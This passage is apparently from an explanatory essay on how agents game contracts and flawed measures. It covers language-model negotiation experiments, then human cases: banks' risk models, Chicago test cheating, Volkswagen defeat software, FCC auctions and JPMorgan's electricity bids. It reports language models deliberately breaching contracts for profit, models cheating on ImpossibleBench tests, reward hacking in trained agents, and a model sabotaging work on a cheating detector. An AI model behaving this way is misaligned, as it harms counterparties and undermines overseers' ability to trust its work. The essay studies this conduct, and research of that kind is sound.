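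In the main version, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a caterer. The two negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds. The contract then runs for eleven weeks that alternate between payment and production. The six environments vary widely in predictability. In the least predictable, a caterer who orders twelve tomatoes may receive as few as six, prices can double or triple, and up to two units of each ingredient may spoil every week. Only the caterer sees these shortfalls, price changes and spoilage.

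The models were free to write terms for these accidents, such as letting the customer deduct money for a short delivery or letting the caterer make up the shortfall later. They never added such terms unless the researchers prompted them to. They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15% of the contracts left at least one side worse off than with no deal. In one of the two least predictable environments, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average.

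A simple program did better than the models. It starts with a high target, lowers it as the deadline approaches, and makes small random changes to the other side's last offer. It doesn't know the other side's private information either, so lacking that information can't alone explain the models' worse results.

When prompted to write contingency clauses, the models included more of them, but the contracts became little more complete or easier to fulfil. The models seem to have had trouble working out which clauses would help, so at least in drafting, they could not yet out-think a designer.

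### Language models that break contracts

The models were much better at finding profitable ways to break a contract. Sajja and colleagues tested this separately with 180 ready-made contracts, so that bad drafting couldn't explain a breach. Each model played against programs, including one that keeps its side of the contract as long as the other side does.

As the customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the terms first in 90% of games against this partner, typically by withholding the final payment after the caterer had delivered everything. It ended up with $366 on average, compared with $344 for a program that kept to the contract. The table shows the results with the models as the caterer.

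| Caterer | Games in which it broke the terms first | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | $53.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | $54.70 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | $40.70 |
| Program that keeps to the contract | 2.8% | $49.00 |

Bad luck, which can stop a caterer from delivering, doesn't explain most of these figures. The models broke terms at about the same rate whether the contract was easy or hard to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning, assisted by a language model, classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the caterers' as deliberate. One Claude Opus 5 caterer delivered what it owed until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients.

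These rates need careful interpretation because nobody enforces the contracts in this game, so the customer can keep the last payment without penalty. If a court could order it to pay, it could no longer profit this way. The result mostly shows that a promise alone isn't enough to make a model pay when it has been told to maximise its earnings.

The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% when the researchers simply told the models not to break terms first, or that they would deal with the same partner again. With both changes, the customers' earnings fell back towards those of the program that keeps to the contract, and the caterers earned substantially less than the program. This suggests that gains from breaches had been offsetting some poor decisions about what to buy and cook.

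### A principal who learns what share to pay

A contract that pays a share of measured output is easier to enforce. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) tested one in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*. An agent answers questions by running a language model. The agent chooses between a cheap model and a better, more expensive one, and decides how many tokens (pieces of text) the model may produce before it answers. The principal sees only how many answers are right, and pays the agent a share α of their value.

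More tokens help, but less and less. Sreenivas and Larson describe a model's accuracy after *x* tokens as

*M*(1 − e^(−*kx*)),

where *M* is the best accuracy the model can reach and *k* is how quickly it gets there. If a token costs *c*, the first point of accuracy costs about *c*/(*Mk*), which they call τ. The agent stops when another token costs him more than his share of the improvement. This leaves accuracy at *M*(1 − τ/α), and the principal keeps

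(1 − α)*M*(1 − τ/α).

For a single model, her best share is √τ. A second model complicates this because the agent switches to it at some share. The table uses the values that Sreenivas and Larson fitted for two small Llama models on a set of mathematics problems. The last column is in points of accuracy.

| Agent's share | Model he uses | Accuracy | What the principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | cheap | 43% | 37 |
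| 36% | cheap | 47% | 30 |
| 37% | better | 71% | 44 |
| 60% | better | 75% | 30 |

A principal who knew only about the cheap model would pay 14%. If she raised the share slightly as a test, she would lose money and probably return to 14%. She would find the better contract only if she tried a share of at least 37%.

Sreenivas and Larson then had the game played by two simple learning programs, which try their options many times and move towards those that have earned the most. The agent's program trained for 2,000 rounds and learned to switch models at a share of 41%, compared with the 37% predicted by the theory. The principal's program then spent 3,000 rounds trying 21 different shares against the trained agent, and settled close to the best one without any information about which models the agent had. This suggests that a principal can sometimes benefit from a useful action that the agent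 knows of and she hasn't thought of, just by trying different payments.

The agreement with theory is less impressive than it looks, for three reasons. First, the agent's program received inputs that already had the mathematical form of the theoretical solution, though a version without this help showed similar trends more slowly. Second, the agent had stopped learning before the principal started, so it couldn't react to the principal's experiments, for example by holding out at low shares to make the principal pay more. Third, answers were graded against an answer key, so the agent could raise measured accuracy only by raising true accuracy.

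Sreenivas and Larson also tried a much stronger language model in the agent's role. It mostly picked the right model to run but not the right number of tokens.

### Whether more capable agents game more

Researchers who train agents on a flawed measure can test directly whether greater capability makes gaming worse. An early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce presented in 2020. In it, simulated workers learned to earn money while a simulated government learned to tax them.

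Some workers learned to alternate between periods of high and low income, which saves tax whenever the rate falls at higher incomes. If the rate is 50% on the first $10,000 and 10% above that, a worker who earns $10,000 in each of two years pays $10,000 in total, while one who earns $20,000 in one year and nothing in the next pays $6,000. The learned tax system still achieved a 16% better balance of equality and productivity than a standard formula from the economist Emmanuel Saez. The government in this simulation kept adjusting its rates while the workers were learning to avoid them, so it could take their tricks into account.

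In 2022, Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt compared agents of different capability that were rewarded by the same measure. In one of their simulations, a trained program drives a car joining a busy motorway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Programs with small networks joined the traffic. Programs with larger networks stopped the car before joining, because merging slows the other cars. This raised the average speed, but it also raised the average journey time because the stopped car never arrived.

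Across four simulated settings, more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed measure and lower on the true goal. The change was sometimes abrupt, as with the car. A designer who had tested only the small networks would have seen nothing wrong.

In the same year, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models to score highly on a reward model, a program that predicts how much people will like an answer. To avoid asking people thousands of questions, they treated a large reward model's scores as the true scores and trained smaller reward models to predict them. They then optimised answers against the smaller models and tracked how the large model scored them.

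When they simply picked the best of many answers, the true score followed a curve of the form

*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The score rises until *d* reaches *a*/(2*b*) and then falls, and at *a*/*b* all the improvement has gone. Larger imitations, which copied the judge better, allowed more improvement before the fall.

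Making the language model itself larger had much less effect. Gao and his co-authors compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one wrote better answers initially and gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between its measured and true scores was about the same, so the stronger agent didn't game the measure more. The driving result may have differed because the larger driving program had discovered a new kind of action, while both language models were exploiting the same scattered errors in the measure. The comparison also covers only two model sizes, which limits how far it can be generalised.

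Evidence from 2025 is closer to Pan's result. ImpossibleBench, by Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini, gives a language model a programming task with tests that contradict the instructions, so the model can pass only by breaking the rules. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on one set of tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more than weaker ones. This comparison is suggestive, but the models differ in training as well as capability, and companies have since released much stronger ones. Hiding the tests from the models nearly eliminated the cheating.

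In a November 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write a program for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

Baker's model and Carroll's both assume that the agent's aims stay fixed while the principal chooses a contract. In this experiment, a flawed reward changed what the agent did elsewhere, which makes the harm from a loophole harder to predict. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although it went on cheating at the tasks. The study didn't compare models of different sizes, so it doesn't show whether a more capable model would have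 been affected more.

### What the experimenter already knows

In most of these experiments, the experimenters listed the agent's possible actions in advance. The students in Melbourne had a table with the payoff for every combination of choices. The caterers in Sajja and colleagues' game could write anything they liked in a contract, but afterwards they could only buy ingredients and cook. The agent in Sreenivas and Larson's experiment could choose from two language models and 21 token budgets. Participants might calculate better than the experimenters expected, but they couldn't take an action the experimenters hadn't thought of.

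In some experiments, including the simulations in *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, the principal understands the world better than the agent does. Across twenty small random worlds, she promised larger payments than she would have to a well-informed agent and still ended up better off, because the agent overestimated how much of the money he would receive. If the agent were cleverer than the principal, she would be more likely to make the mistakes.

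The training experiments come closer to the case that matters here, because the program can discover a trick like parking the car without anyone having thought of it first. But Pan and his co-authors could recognise the trick only because they also had the true goal written down as a number, which they didn't use to reward the program. A designer who had that number would normally use it as the reward.

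ImpossibleBench avoids part of this problem. It doesn't need a list of ways to cheat, or a perfect measure of good work, because an honest model can't pass. But the method works only for tasks that are impossible to do honestly. On an ordinary task, a pass doesn't show whether the agent cheated, and a trick that fools both the test and the person checking the work is recorded as a success.

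## Field studies of gamed targets in public services and regulation

In the field, nobody has the true goal written down as a number, so researchers can measure gaming only if they find a second source of information that the regulated party doesn't control. They have found one for banks, schools, hospitals and carmakers, all of which knew the measure better than their regulators did. Banks come closest to an agent who out-thinks the designer, because they build the models the regulator uses to judge them.

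### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. The first international Basel agreement, in 1988, required the same capital for most company loans however risky they were, so a bank could earn more by lending to riskier firms. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks estimate each borrower's probability of default with their own models. The lower the estimate, the less capital the loan needed. Supervisors had to approve every model, and many banks had more than 100 models, with thousands of parameters.

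*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies the 45 German banks that chose the model-based approach. Supervisors approved one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's capital requirements could depend on its own estimates for some loans but not for others.

Suppose two of these banks lend to the same toolmaker. Both must estimate the chance that it will default within a year, but only one can hold less capital by giving a lower estimate. Behn and colleagues found that, for the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when capital depended on them. For a typical borrower, this difference reduces the capital behind an unsecured loan of €1 million from about €60,000 to €52,000.

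They also compared the estimates that counted with the defaults that followed.

| Bank's estimate of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using the estimate | Capital per €100 lent, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | about 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

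The errors were largest for the borrowers who looked safest, which is also where a slightly lower estimate saves the most capital. By a rough calculation, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, for the unsecured part of these loans. The years studied, 2008 to 2012, included a recession, so even honest forecasts might have been too low. But the same banks' estimates were about right or slightly too high for loans where the estimates didn't affect required capital.

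The banks seem to have known their estimates were too low, because they charged more interest on the loans with lower estimates, even to the same firm. However, Behn and colleagues could work out interest rates for only a small part of the sample. Honest errors could also produce low estimates. If several banks misjudge a borrower, the most optimistic one is the most likely to win the loan, so the estimates for loans actually made will be too low on average. Behn and colleagues can't rule out that this also happened, but either explanation leaves the bank with too little capital.

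The understatement was also hard to spot. The errors were concentrated in new loans. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules, a change supervisors would have noticed. Banks couldn't change an approved model without permission, but they could perhaps leave out a loan officer's private unfavourable impressions of a borrower. The approved models were better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, even though their estimates were too low.

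It's less clear that more sophisticated banks gamed more. Banks short of capital understated the risk of default more, as one would expect from their incentives. But the larger of the 45 banks understated it less, perhaps because they had other ways to save capital. Banks that could also estimate how much they would lose in a default reported lower risk overall and suffered higher losses, but these differences mostly lose statistical significance once Behn and colleagues control for differences between firms and banks.

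Supervisors checked one model at a time, which gave them few defaults to learn from, and they didn't see the interest rates. Regulators later set a minimum for the estimates and limited how far a bank's models could reduce its total requirement. In 2017, the European Central Bank began a review of banks' models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations. Some people would go further and have supervisors supply the models, but Behn and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too.

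### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Chicago's schools are a cruder case, because some teachers broke the rules. From 1996, the city put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could eventually dismiss or reassign the staff. Children in certain grades also needed a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up a grade. School staff handled the answer sheets after the test, officially to erase stray marks.

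Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), looked for two signs of cheating. One was a class whose scores jumped one year and then rose unusually little, or fell, the next. The other was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving an identical block of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Even without cheating, a class's scores might jump because it had a good teacher, or its answers might be similar because it had spent months on fractions. In most classes the two signs were almost unrelated, but jumps became sharply more common among the classes with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating, which they estimate happened in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year.

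After the reforms, cheating rose only in low-scoring classes, where teachers had the most to fear. It was also 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where a teacher who cheated would have to work with two different sets of answers.

In 2002, the city let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting 117 classes a few weeks after the official test. Trained outsiders gave a different version of the test and kept the papers under guard. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for reading, where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

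| Classes retested | Gain over the previous year on the official test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers only | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains only | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and mathematics together) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

Pupils may have tried less hard on the retest because it didn't count towards anything, but this can explain only a small part of the suspected classes' losses. Lower effort would have reduced scores in every group, and the last two groups lost few points or none. The third group matters because the city had recently been choosing classes to retest by their gains alone, which also picks out classes with the best teachers. The city investigated 29 classes and began disciplinary action against a number of staff. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one case in the previous decade that had led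 to disciplinary action.

### Targets with a line to cross

Under Chicago's 15% rule, a school just below the threshold had much more to gain from a few extra points than one far above it. English ambulance services also had a threshold to meet, as they were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. From the early 2000s, the government published ratings that could lead to managers of failing services losing their jobs.

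In 2006, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how ambulance services responded to an eight-minute target for life-threatening calls. Recorded response times clustered just below eight minutes, with suspiciously few just above, and inspectors found that about a third of services had "corrected" their times. The services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they put in that category ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Differences between patients could not easily explain so wide a range.

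Ambulances in England did get faster, however. Bevan and Richard Hamblin pointed out in 2009 that all four countries of the United Kingdom had the same response-time target, but only England tied it to published ratings and only England met it. The others missed it by wide margins. Some of England's lead probably came from altered response times, but many records would have to have been altered to account for all of it.

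The four-hour target for emergency departments is even stronger evidence that a cluster of results just inside a limit doesn't prove gaming. Departments had to deal with patients within four hours, and large numbers left just before the limit. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this spike to estimate that the target shortened the affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. The target also led doctors to admit more people to hospital, which ends the measured wait but costs money. Yet deaths among the affected patients fell by 14%, apparently because they were treated sooner.

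In 2017, the health service changed the ambulance standard for the most urgent calls to an average response time, along with a limit that nine calls in ten must meet. An average gives less reason to shave a few seconds off a recorded time. Recording 8:05 as 7:59 used to turn a failure into a success, but it lowers an average over 100 calls by only 0.06 seconds.

The United States government rewarded agencies that ran a federal job training programme according to how many trainees had jobs on the day they formally left it. An agency could choose that day, up to 90 days after the training ended. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found that agencies released trainees with jobs promptly and kept the others enrolled in case they found work. A trainee who worked for only one week in those 90 days could count as a success. Courty and Marschke concluded that managing the dates made the programme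 less effective because it took up time and money. The government later measured employment about three months after trainees had left, which removed most of the benefit of choosing the date.

### Cars that perform well on test day

European carmakers knew exactly how the official test of fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions worked. They could, for instance, fully charge the battery beforehand to reduce the load on the engine. After the European Union began limiting each maker's average emissions in 2009, the official figures improved quickly.

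Mathias Reynaert and James Sallee compared these figures with the fuel that Dutch drivers actually bought, and found that the gap had grown sharply. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that tracked the gap across Europe, put it at about 9% for new cars in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Reynaert and Sallee also calculated in 2021 that buyers may have gained on balance. Gaming a test is cheaper than improving an engine, and competition leads carmakers to pass on some of the saving through lower prices, but the gaming still harmed the climate.

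Volkswagen went further and broke the law by installing software in its diesel cars that recognised official tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the pollution controls down at other times. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. One model emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

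The European Union introduced a stricter laboratory test and added road tests for nitrogen oxides. It also requires new cars to record how much fuel they actually use. The American regulator told carmakers that it would add tests to the standard ones, but declined to say what they would be.

### Audits, secrecy and second measures

Unannounced checks work well when inspectors can measure what matters. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the limit. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and sent other people to repeat some of the readings without warning. Auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

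Money also limits audits. Chicago could afford to retest about 120 of its roughly 5,000 classes a year. If it had chosen them at random, a cheat would have had about a 1 in 40 chance of being retested, so only a penalty more than 40 times the gain from cheating would have deterred him. Retesting suspicious classes greatly improves the odds of catching cheats. Jacob and Levitt thought that about 200 classes cheated each year, and they retested 76 suspected classes, so if the suspicions were right, they reached over a third of them. This advantage depends on cheats not knowing, or not caring, what looks suspicious.

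Bank supervisors have a harder problem because nobody can directly measure a borrower's probability of default. They can't check a bank's estimate by repeating a reading, and they may wait years for enough defaults to show that it was too low. An agent is similarly protected from audits when its work takes a long time to evaluate.

Secrecy about the measure can help even if the designer knows less than the agent. Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer studied a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. If he knows how his employer will reward each task, he concentrates on the easy one. If he doesn't know which task will count for more, he can protect himself by doing some of both. This works only if he dislikes risk, and his employer has to compensate him for the riskier pay. It also fails if he can work out what she will measure. Volkswagen's software detected when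 a car was being tested, so keeping the test date secret would not have stopped it.

A second measure limits what an agent can gain by distorting the first. Under the final version of Basel III, agreed in 2017, a bank's models can't reduce its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard rules give. If those rules would require €8 billion of capital, its models can't bring the figure below €5.8 billion. The regulator can set this limit without knowing how the bank lowers its estimates. Another rule, the leverage ratio, requires capital in proportion to a bank's total lending and other exposures, whatever their risk. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules of this kind, combined with high capital requirements. A bank can't get round the leverage ratio by calling a risky loan safe, but the ratio gives it a reason to prefer risky loans, since they require no more capital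 than safe ones. Regulators moved to risk estimates because of that problem, and they keep both rules to try to offset the weaknesses of each.

### The gaming that nobody found

All of this evidence comes from detected gaming, so it is a poor guide to how much gaming there is. Jacob and Levitt measured what their method missed in an unusually direct way, by altering real answer sheets on a computer and running the method on the results.

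| Simulated cheating | Caught if the altered questions form a block | Caught if the altered questions are scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers, a quarter of the class | 4% | 2% |
| Six answers, half the class | under 60% | 34% |

If every cheating teacher had altered six scattered answers for half the class, a detected rate of 4% to 5% would mean that teachers had cheated in 12% to 15% of classes. This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how the teachers cheated. But a teacher who had read the published article would know to avoid blocks of identical answers.

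Careless agents are easier to find. *Loopholes* (Jehiel and Newman, 2009) mentions a typist at an American manufacturer that paid by the keystroke. She ate lunch at her desk with one hand and hit the most convenient key with the other. The firm noticed because she earned far more than anyone else, and it went back to fixed wages and close supervision. If she had added only 5% to her count, she might have kept the extra pay, and the case might never have been recorded.

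Luck played a part in the larger cases too. The research group that commissioned the tests in West Virginia had hoped to show that diesel cars sold in America were clean. Behn and colleagues could compare two kinds of estimate for the same firm only because supervisors took years to approve all the models. That comparison became impossible once every portfolio had moved to the new rules, although the banks still had the same reason to understate their risks.

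The record may also make gaming look more typical of targets than it is, because a target that works attracts less attention than a scandal. But this bias doesn't make up for the undetected cases, which probably include the most skilful gaming. If more capable agents leave fewer traces, a study that counts detected gaming could find that they game less than clumsy agents when they actually game more.

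## Unforeseen moves in auctions, electricity markets and loan contracts

Gaming is easier to reconstruct when every move leaves a record. Auctions and electricity markets keep records of all bids, and a loan contract sets out in writing what the borrower may do. Specialists wrote these rules, some with help from leading auction theorists, yet skilled participants still found moves that the designers hadn't planned for. Carelessness is therefore an unlikely explanation for the gaps. Once someone understood a move, they usually closed the gap that allowed it, but a related gap often opened.

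### Messages in the last three digits

In 1994, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio licences in a format that economists had helped to design. The FCC offers many licences at once, and bidding proceeds in rounds. After each round, it publishes every bid and the bidder's name. The auction ends when a round passes with no new bid on any licence.

Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, searched the 23,157 bids in a 1996–97 auction for signs that bidders were using them to send messages. In one case, U S West and McLeod both wanted a licence for Rochester, Minnesota, the FCC's market number 378. When U S West raised its offer there to $875,000, it also bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been leading with $287,000. McLeod could see from the last three digits that the Waterloo bid was a response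 to its bidding in Rochester. It had to bid $345,000 to regain the lead in Waterloo. When McLeod bid for Rochester again, U S West outbid it in Marshalltown with $62,378, and McLeod gave up on Rochester.

Unlike bidders rigging a second-price auction, these bidders did not need to meet or pay each other. Cramton and Schwartz found 37 such episodes, and the retaliating bidder won the licence it wanted in 19 of them. They estimated that the winning prices of those licences were only $12 million to $18 million too low, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion.

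The true loss may have been much larger, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum. Cramton and Schwartz controlled for differences between markets and found that, on the two blocks of licences open to large firms, these six paid about $3.06 per person covered, compared with $4.41 for the other bidders. The six might have been better at finding bargains for other reasons. On the third block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same before controlling for market differences.

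The FCC moved to fine one bidder $650,000, and in later auctions it made bidders choose from a short menu of fixed increases, so they could no longer choose the digits of their bids. But the digits may not have mattered much. Retaliation succeeded in 12 of the 23 episodes that used a market number and in 7 of the 14 that didn't. For example, when NextWave kept outbidding NorthCoast in Canton, Ohio, NorthCoast bid in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave had led for about 100 rounds. NextWave outbid NorthCoast to regain Harrisburg and stopped bidding in Canton. A menu of increases doesn't prevent such retaliation. In some later auctions, the FCC made it harder by hiding bidders' names until the end, since a bidder can't easily punish a rival it can't identify.

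### Owners who kept a station back

In the incentive auction of 2016–17, the FCC bought licences from television stations for $10.1 billion and sold the frequencies to mobile phone companies for $19.6 billion. It offered each station a price that fell from round to round. A station that found the price too low stayed on the air, and the FCC reserved a channel for it in the part of the spectrum it wasn't selling. When there was no longer room there for a station still bidding, the FCC bought its licence at the current price.

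Paul Milgrom and Ilya Segal proved that honest bidding is a dominant strategy in this kind of auction for an owner with one station, but many owners had several. Suppose a town has four stations, A, B, C and D, worth $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $50 million to their owners, and the FCC has room for only two. One firm owns both A and B.

| | Firm bids honestly | Firm keeps B out of the auction |
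|---|---|---|
| Stations that stay on the air | C and D | B and D |
| Price at which the FCC buys the others | $30 million | $50 million |
| What the firm ends up with | $60 million | $50 million and a station worth $20 million |
| What the FCC pays | $60 million | $100 million |

Unlike a bidder in a second-price auction, the firm can influence its own price, because its decision about B sets the price of A. Milgrom and Segal also proved that a group of separate owners can't all benefit by deviating from honesty. In the example, a separate owner of station B would lose $10 million by staying out and would want compensation, but a firm that owns both stations gains more than that on A.

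*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2025) estimated what each eligible station was worth and simulated the auction with and without this kind of withholding. In the simulations, withholding raised the FCC's payments by 13.5% for the amount of spectrum the FCC eventually bought, and by 42.4% for the larger amount it had first aimed for. Owners of single stations, like the owner of C in the example, gained almost as much as owners of several. Only a few stations had to stay out of the auction to produce these results.

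The simulation shows what owners had an incentive to do, but it can't establish why a particular station stayed on the air. The behavior of private equity firms fits the simulation. They bought stations before the auction, sold 40% of them to the FCC at a profit, and sold another 54% soon afterwards at a loss. But these firms held only a small fraction of the jointly owned stations.

This gap was less surprising than the coded bids. Economists already knew that power companies could raise prices by withholding supply, and a congressman had asked the FCC about speculators in 2014. The proof that honest bidding was the best strategy didn't cover owners with several stations. Doraszelski and colleagues propose a rule that would stop such owners from withdrawing only the stations unlikely to sell for much. In their simulations, it removes 71% to 89% of the extra cost. The FCC had already finished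 the auction by then, so nobody has tried the rule on real bidders, who might find a way around it.

### JPMorgan and the make-whole payment

California's grid operator, CAISO, buys electricity through daily auctions. Its software chooses which power plants will run the next day and adjusts their output during that day. If market prices don't cover a chosen plant's bid, CAISO pays the difference. Without this make-whole payment, owners would bid higher to avoid running at a loss.

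In 2010, JPMorgan had the right to sell the output of some old gas plants in southern California. The plants cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run, while the market price was usually $30 to $35, so the state's grid operator, CAISO, seldom needed them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees these markets, describes how JPMorgan made the plants profitable in its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013).

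CAISO let sellers charge up to twice a plant's estimated cost for the lowest output at which it could run. JPMorgan asked for the maximum, about $90 per megawatt-hour, and offered to pay CAISO $30 for each megawatt-hour above that minimum. Suppose the minimum is 100 megawatt-hours and full output is 200. The first 100 cost CAISO $9,000 and the next 100 reduce the bill by $3,000, so the plant seems to cost $30 per megawatt-hour and the software selects it. The next day, JPMorgan priced output above the minimum slightly higher than the market, and CAISO usually had the plant run at its minimum. CAISO then owed $90 for each megawatt-hour that it could have bought elsewhere for about $35. A flaw in the formula also let JPMorgan keep the market revenue for the same electricity.

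On 22 September 2010, one plant lost $34,605 at market prices but received a make-whole payment of $159,987. Over about six months, two plants turned a market loss of $7.6 million into a profit of $27 million. An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the firm could use the method at all its California plants.

CAISO asked for a change to the rule in March 2011, and JPMorgan found other moves. One relied on the software planning only one day at a time. JPMorgan bid very low for the last hours of one day, so its plants were running at full power at midnight. It then bid $999 per megawatt-hour for the next two hours. A large plant can't stop instantly, and the software accounted for this limit, so CAISO paid $999 for electricity when the market price was about $12.

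FERC counted 12 strategies in California and the Midwest, ten of which JPMorgan began while the investigation was under way. The strategies led to five rule changes. JPMorgan could learn by trial, because daily reports showed how the software had responded to its bids. Some attempts failed. The Midwestern software did not pay for one pattern, which cost the firm $139,000 in a day. Another would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if a human operator hadn't stepped in.

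In 2013, JPMorgan agreed to give up $125 million in profits and pay a $285 million penalty. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. FERC could pursue moves that no specific rule prohibited because it enforces a general ban on manipulation. That ban exists because no list of forbidden acts could be complete.

In the Los Angeles Times article *JPMorgan settles energy market rigging case for $410 million*, consumer advocate Mark Toney said the sum felt like "the cost of doing business". CAISO's head of market monitoring disagreed. Roughly, a firm that gains $125 million if nobody notices and loses $285 million if somebody does comes out ahead on average if the chance of being caught is below about 30%. The penalty was large enough to deter such moves in a market whose operator examines every bid, but it would be too small for moves that usually escape notice.

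### The same payment, with batteries

The individual fixes kept working, but the make-whole payment caused further problems when batteries entered the market. It was designed for plants that are expensive to start and slow to adjust, unlike batteries. Battery capacity in CAISO's markets grew from about 500 megawatts in 2020 to more than 10,000 in 2024.

Suppose a battery's owner sells electricity a day ahead for delivery at 7 p.m. for $50, and then discharges the battery at 5 p.m. At 7 p.m. the battery is empty, so the owner has to buy the electricity back at the current price, say $200. The prospect of that loss would normally be a good reason to save some charge. If a make-whole payment covers much of the loss, the owner has less reason to do so, and can bid in ways that make the payment larger. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2025), batteries received about $58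 million in make-whole payments between January 2022 and September 2024, about 8% of all such payments, though batteries supplied only 1.7% of the energy.

On 33 days in the summer of 2022, Vista Energy Storage forecast that its battery would be almost empty at midnight, when it knew or should have known that CAISO would keep it half full. Because of the false forecasts, CAISO gave the battery work it couldn't do without first discharging, and had to pay for the discharge. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) puts the resulting make-whole payments at about $1.5 million. Vista gave back $1.67 million and paid a $1 million penalty, without admitting or denying a violation.

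The 2025 repair limits how far a battery's own bid can inflate its make-whole payment. FERC called it a reasonable first step, but CAISO's own market monitors warned that it left the underlying incentive in place. The Department of Market Monitoring's *Comments on Storage Design and Modeling Updated Discussion and Issue Paper* (2026) still described the day-ahead version of the payment as open to gaming. The monitors would rather give batteries no make-whole payment except in narrowly defined cases with a demonstrated need. The designer would then list the cases that deserve payment instead of the abuses to prohibit, though she would sometimes refuse a battery that had a good claim.

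In another case, FERC approved a settlement in April 2026 in which the power company Terra-Gen paid a $4.95 million penalty and gave up $681,007. According to Utility Dive, FERC's investigators alleged that the company had told CAISO a battery was out of order on certain days to avoid buying expensive power. Terra-Gen neither admitted nor denied manipulating the market, but it admitted leaving the market monitor's new concerns about its behaviour out of a report required by an earlier settlement.

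### J.Crew's trademarks

Lenders have no regulator to rewrite a bad clause for them. In 2016, the clothing company J.Crew owed about $1.5 billion on a loan secured partly by its trademarks. Two allowances in the contract together let it invest up to $250 million in foreign subsidiaries that hadn't guaranteed the loan. Another clause let those subsidiaries pass on what they received to companies not bound by the contract. Each clause looked harmless by itself, but J.Crew combined them to move a 72% share of its trademarks, a stake it valued at $250 million, out of the lenders' reach. It then used the trademarks to refinance other debt.

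Both sides had expensive lawyers, so the error needs an explanation. In *Loopholes in Complex Contracts* (2023), Kenneth Ayotte and Adam Badawi offer one based on how lawyers write contracts, which is mostly by adapting old ones. They simulate this with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. Each generation of contracts combines terms from earlier contracts, and terms that have worked well are more likely to survive.

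In the simulation, the parties gradually learn to give the agent more freedom without letting him do more harm. This makes the contracts better on average but also more fragile. An agent with more freedom can bring about more situations that matter to the principal, so the contract has more terms to get wrong. The terms also depend on each other more, since an error in a clause that blocks harmful actions does more damage when the rest of the contract allows more activity.

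A flexible contract can raise both the chance of a serious error and the amount of money the borrower can move. Suppose each protective clause has a 2% chance of containing a serious error. A strict contract needs one such clause and lets the borrower move $10 million, so the lender's expected loss is at most $200,000. A flexible contract needs ten clauses and lets the borrower move $250 million. The chance that at least one clause is faulty is 18%, and the expected loss could be as high as $46 million. The lender may still prefer the flexible contract if the borrower's business gains enough from it.

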